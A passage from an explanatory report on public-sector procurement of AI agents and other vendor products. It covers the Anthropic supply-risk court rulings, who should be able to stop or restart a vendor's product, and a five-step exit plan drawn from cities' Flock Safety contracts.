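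In August the California court ruled for Anthropic again, finding that the designation it was reviewing was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government replied that this ruling did not affect the other designation, because the two were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld that other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

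Anthropic says the government is shutting it out for disagreeing. Its lawyer argued in May that a government unhappy with a model "can just not buy it", in the words of Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's argument still raises a concern for any buyer, because if a vendor can change or restrict a product remotely, the buyer depends on the vendor's judgment when the two may disagree. A school district can't label a vendor a supply risk, but it can choose another vendor or negotiate terms.

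### Who should be able to stop a product, and who can restart it

A switch that the vendor can operate, like the circuit-breaker in the British clauses for suppliers, can stop a faulty letter agent for every county at once. It also lets the vendor, or a government giving the vendor orders, shut down an agent that is working properly.

A buyer could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own servers. But it would then have to find and fix every fault itself, which few schools or benefits offices could do. Most will need to let the vendor keep some control, and how much depends on the harm an unwanted halt would do.

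Halting the letter agent needlessly for a day delays 960 letters, but the clerks can write the 96 urgent ones themselves. A fault that runs all day produces 960 letters that someone may have to check, and frightens some of the claimants who receive them. The office should therefore welcome the vendor's switch. The hospital with the paging agent should be more cautious and require the vendor to phone the laboratory before any halt that can safely wait.

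A vendor's power to restart a product is harder to justify than its power to stop one. The cities in the table complained that Flock had put cameras back, and none complained that it had switched one off. The specimen clause already lets either side stop the product but only the buyer restart it. It also needs to say that if the vendor ordered the halt, the vendor must agree that the fault is fixed before the buyer restarts the product. The vendor could then still prevent harm, and the buyer wouldn't have to cover cameras with plastic sheeting to keep them off.

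### Leaving in an orderly way

Mountain View, California, had turned off its Flock cameras by 2 February 2026, and the council ended the contract on 24 February, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). This was a good order because the city could debate the contract for three weeks without the cameras recording anyone. A benefits office ending its use of a letter agent could follow the same order in five steps. If the exit is planned, staff should have the fallback ready before they begin.

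1. **Revoke the product's access.** The office revokes every login the agent uses, but keeps a read-only account for two of its own staff so that they can still see the records. It gets written confirmation that the vendor has cancelled automatic restarts, then checks its mailing system for a week.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Staff download the complete log before they send the termination letter, because the vendor may close the account when it arrives. They download it again on the last day and compare the two. Any letter dated after the halt needs an explanation.
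3. **Recover the data.** The vendor returns the case notes and drafts in a format that other software can read, and a clerk opens 20 files to make sure. The office also asks for written confirmation that the vendor and its suppliers have deleted their copies. It can't verify this from outside, which is a good reason to give the agent as little data as possible in the first place.
4. **Run the fallback.** Two clerks can cover the urgent letters, but 864 others will pile up every working day. The office needs extra staff or a replacement product within about a week, and the replacement has to pass its own stop test before it takes over.
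5. **Settle the fees.** The contract should say what the office owes for work that is finished, half finished or never started.

Eugene, Oregon, had fair payment terms for ending its Flock contract. The city owed money only for work finished before the termination date, and the two sides could agree on a price for partly finished work, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025).

Everett's agreement is less generous. If Flock commits a serious breach and can't repair it within 30 days, it refunds the prepaid fees for services the city loses through the termination. Suppose the benefits office had paid $60,000 for the year under the same term. The stop control breaks after six months, the office keeps the agent off, and the vendor doesn't fix the control within 30 days. The refund would cover the remaining five months, or $25,000. The office would probably still pay $5,000 for the month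 it waited, which is why the specimen clause cancels the fee from the moment the agent is switched off.

Penalties can also cover what the vendor does after a halt. Arlington Heights, Illinois, let its agreement with Flock lapse while officials negotiated penalties for unauthorised use, then renewed in March 2026, according to Arlington Cardinal's *Arlington Heights, Flock Safety Agree to First Flock Camera System Contract* (2026). A benefits office could ask for a fixed sum for each day the agent runs without the office's permission after a halt. It should also hold back the final payment until it has opened the returned files and the vendor has collected any equipment.
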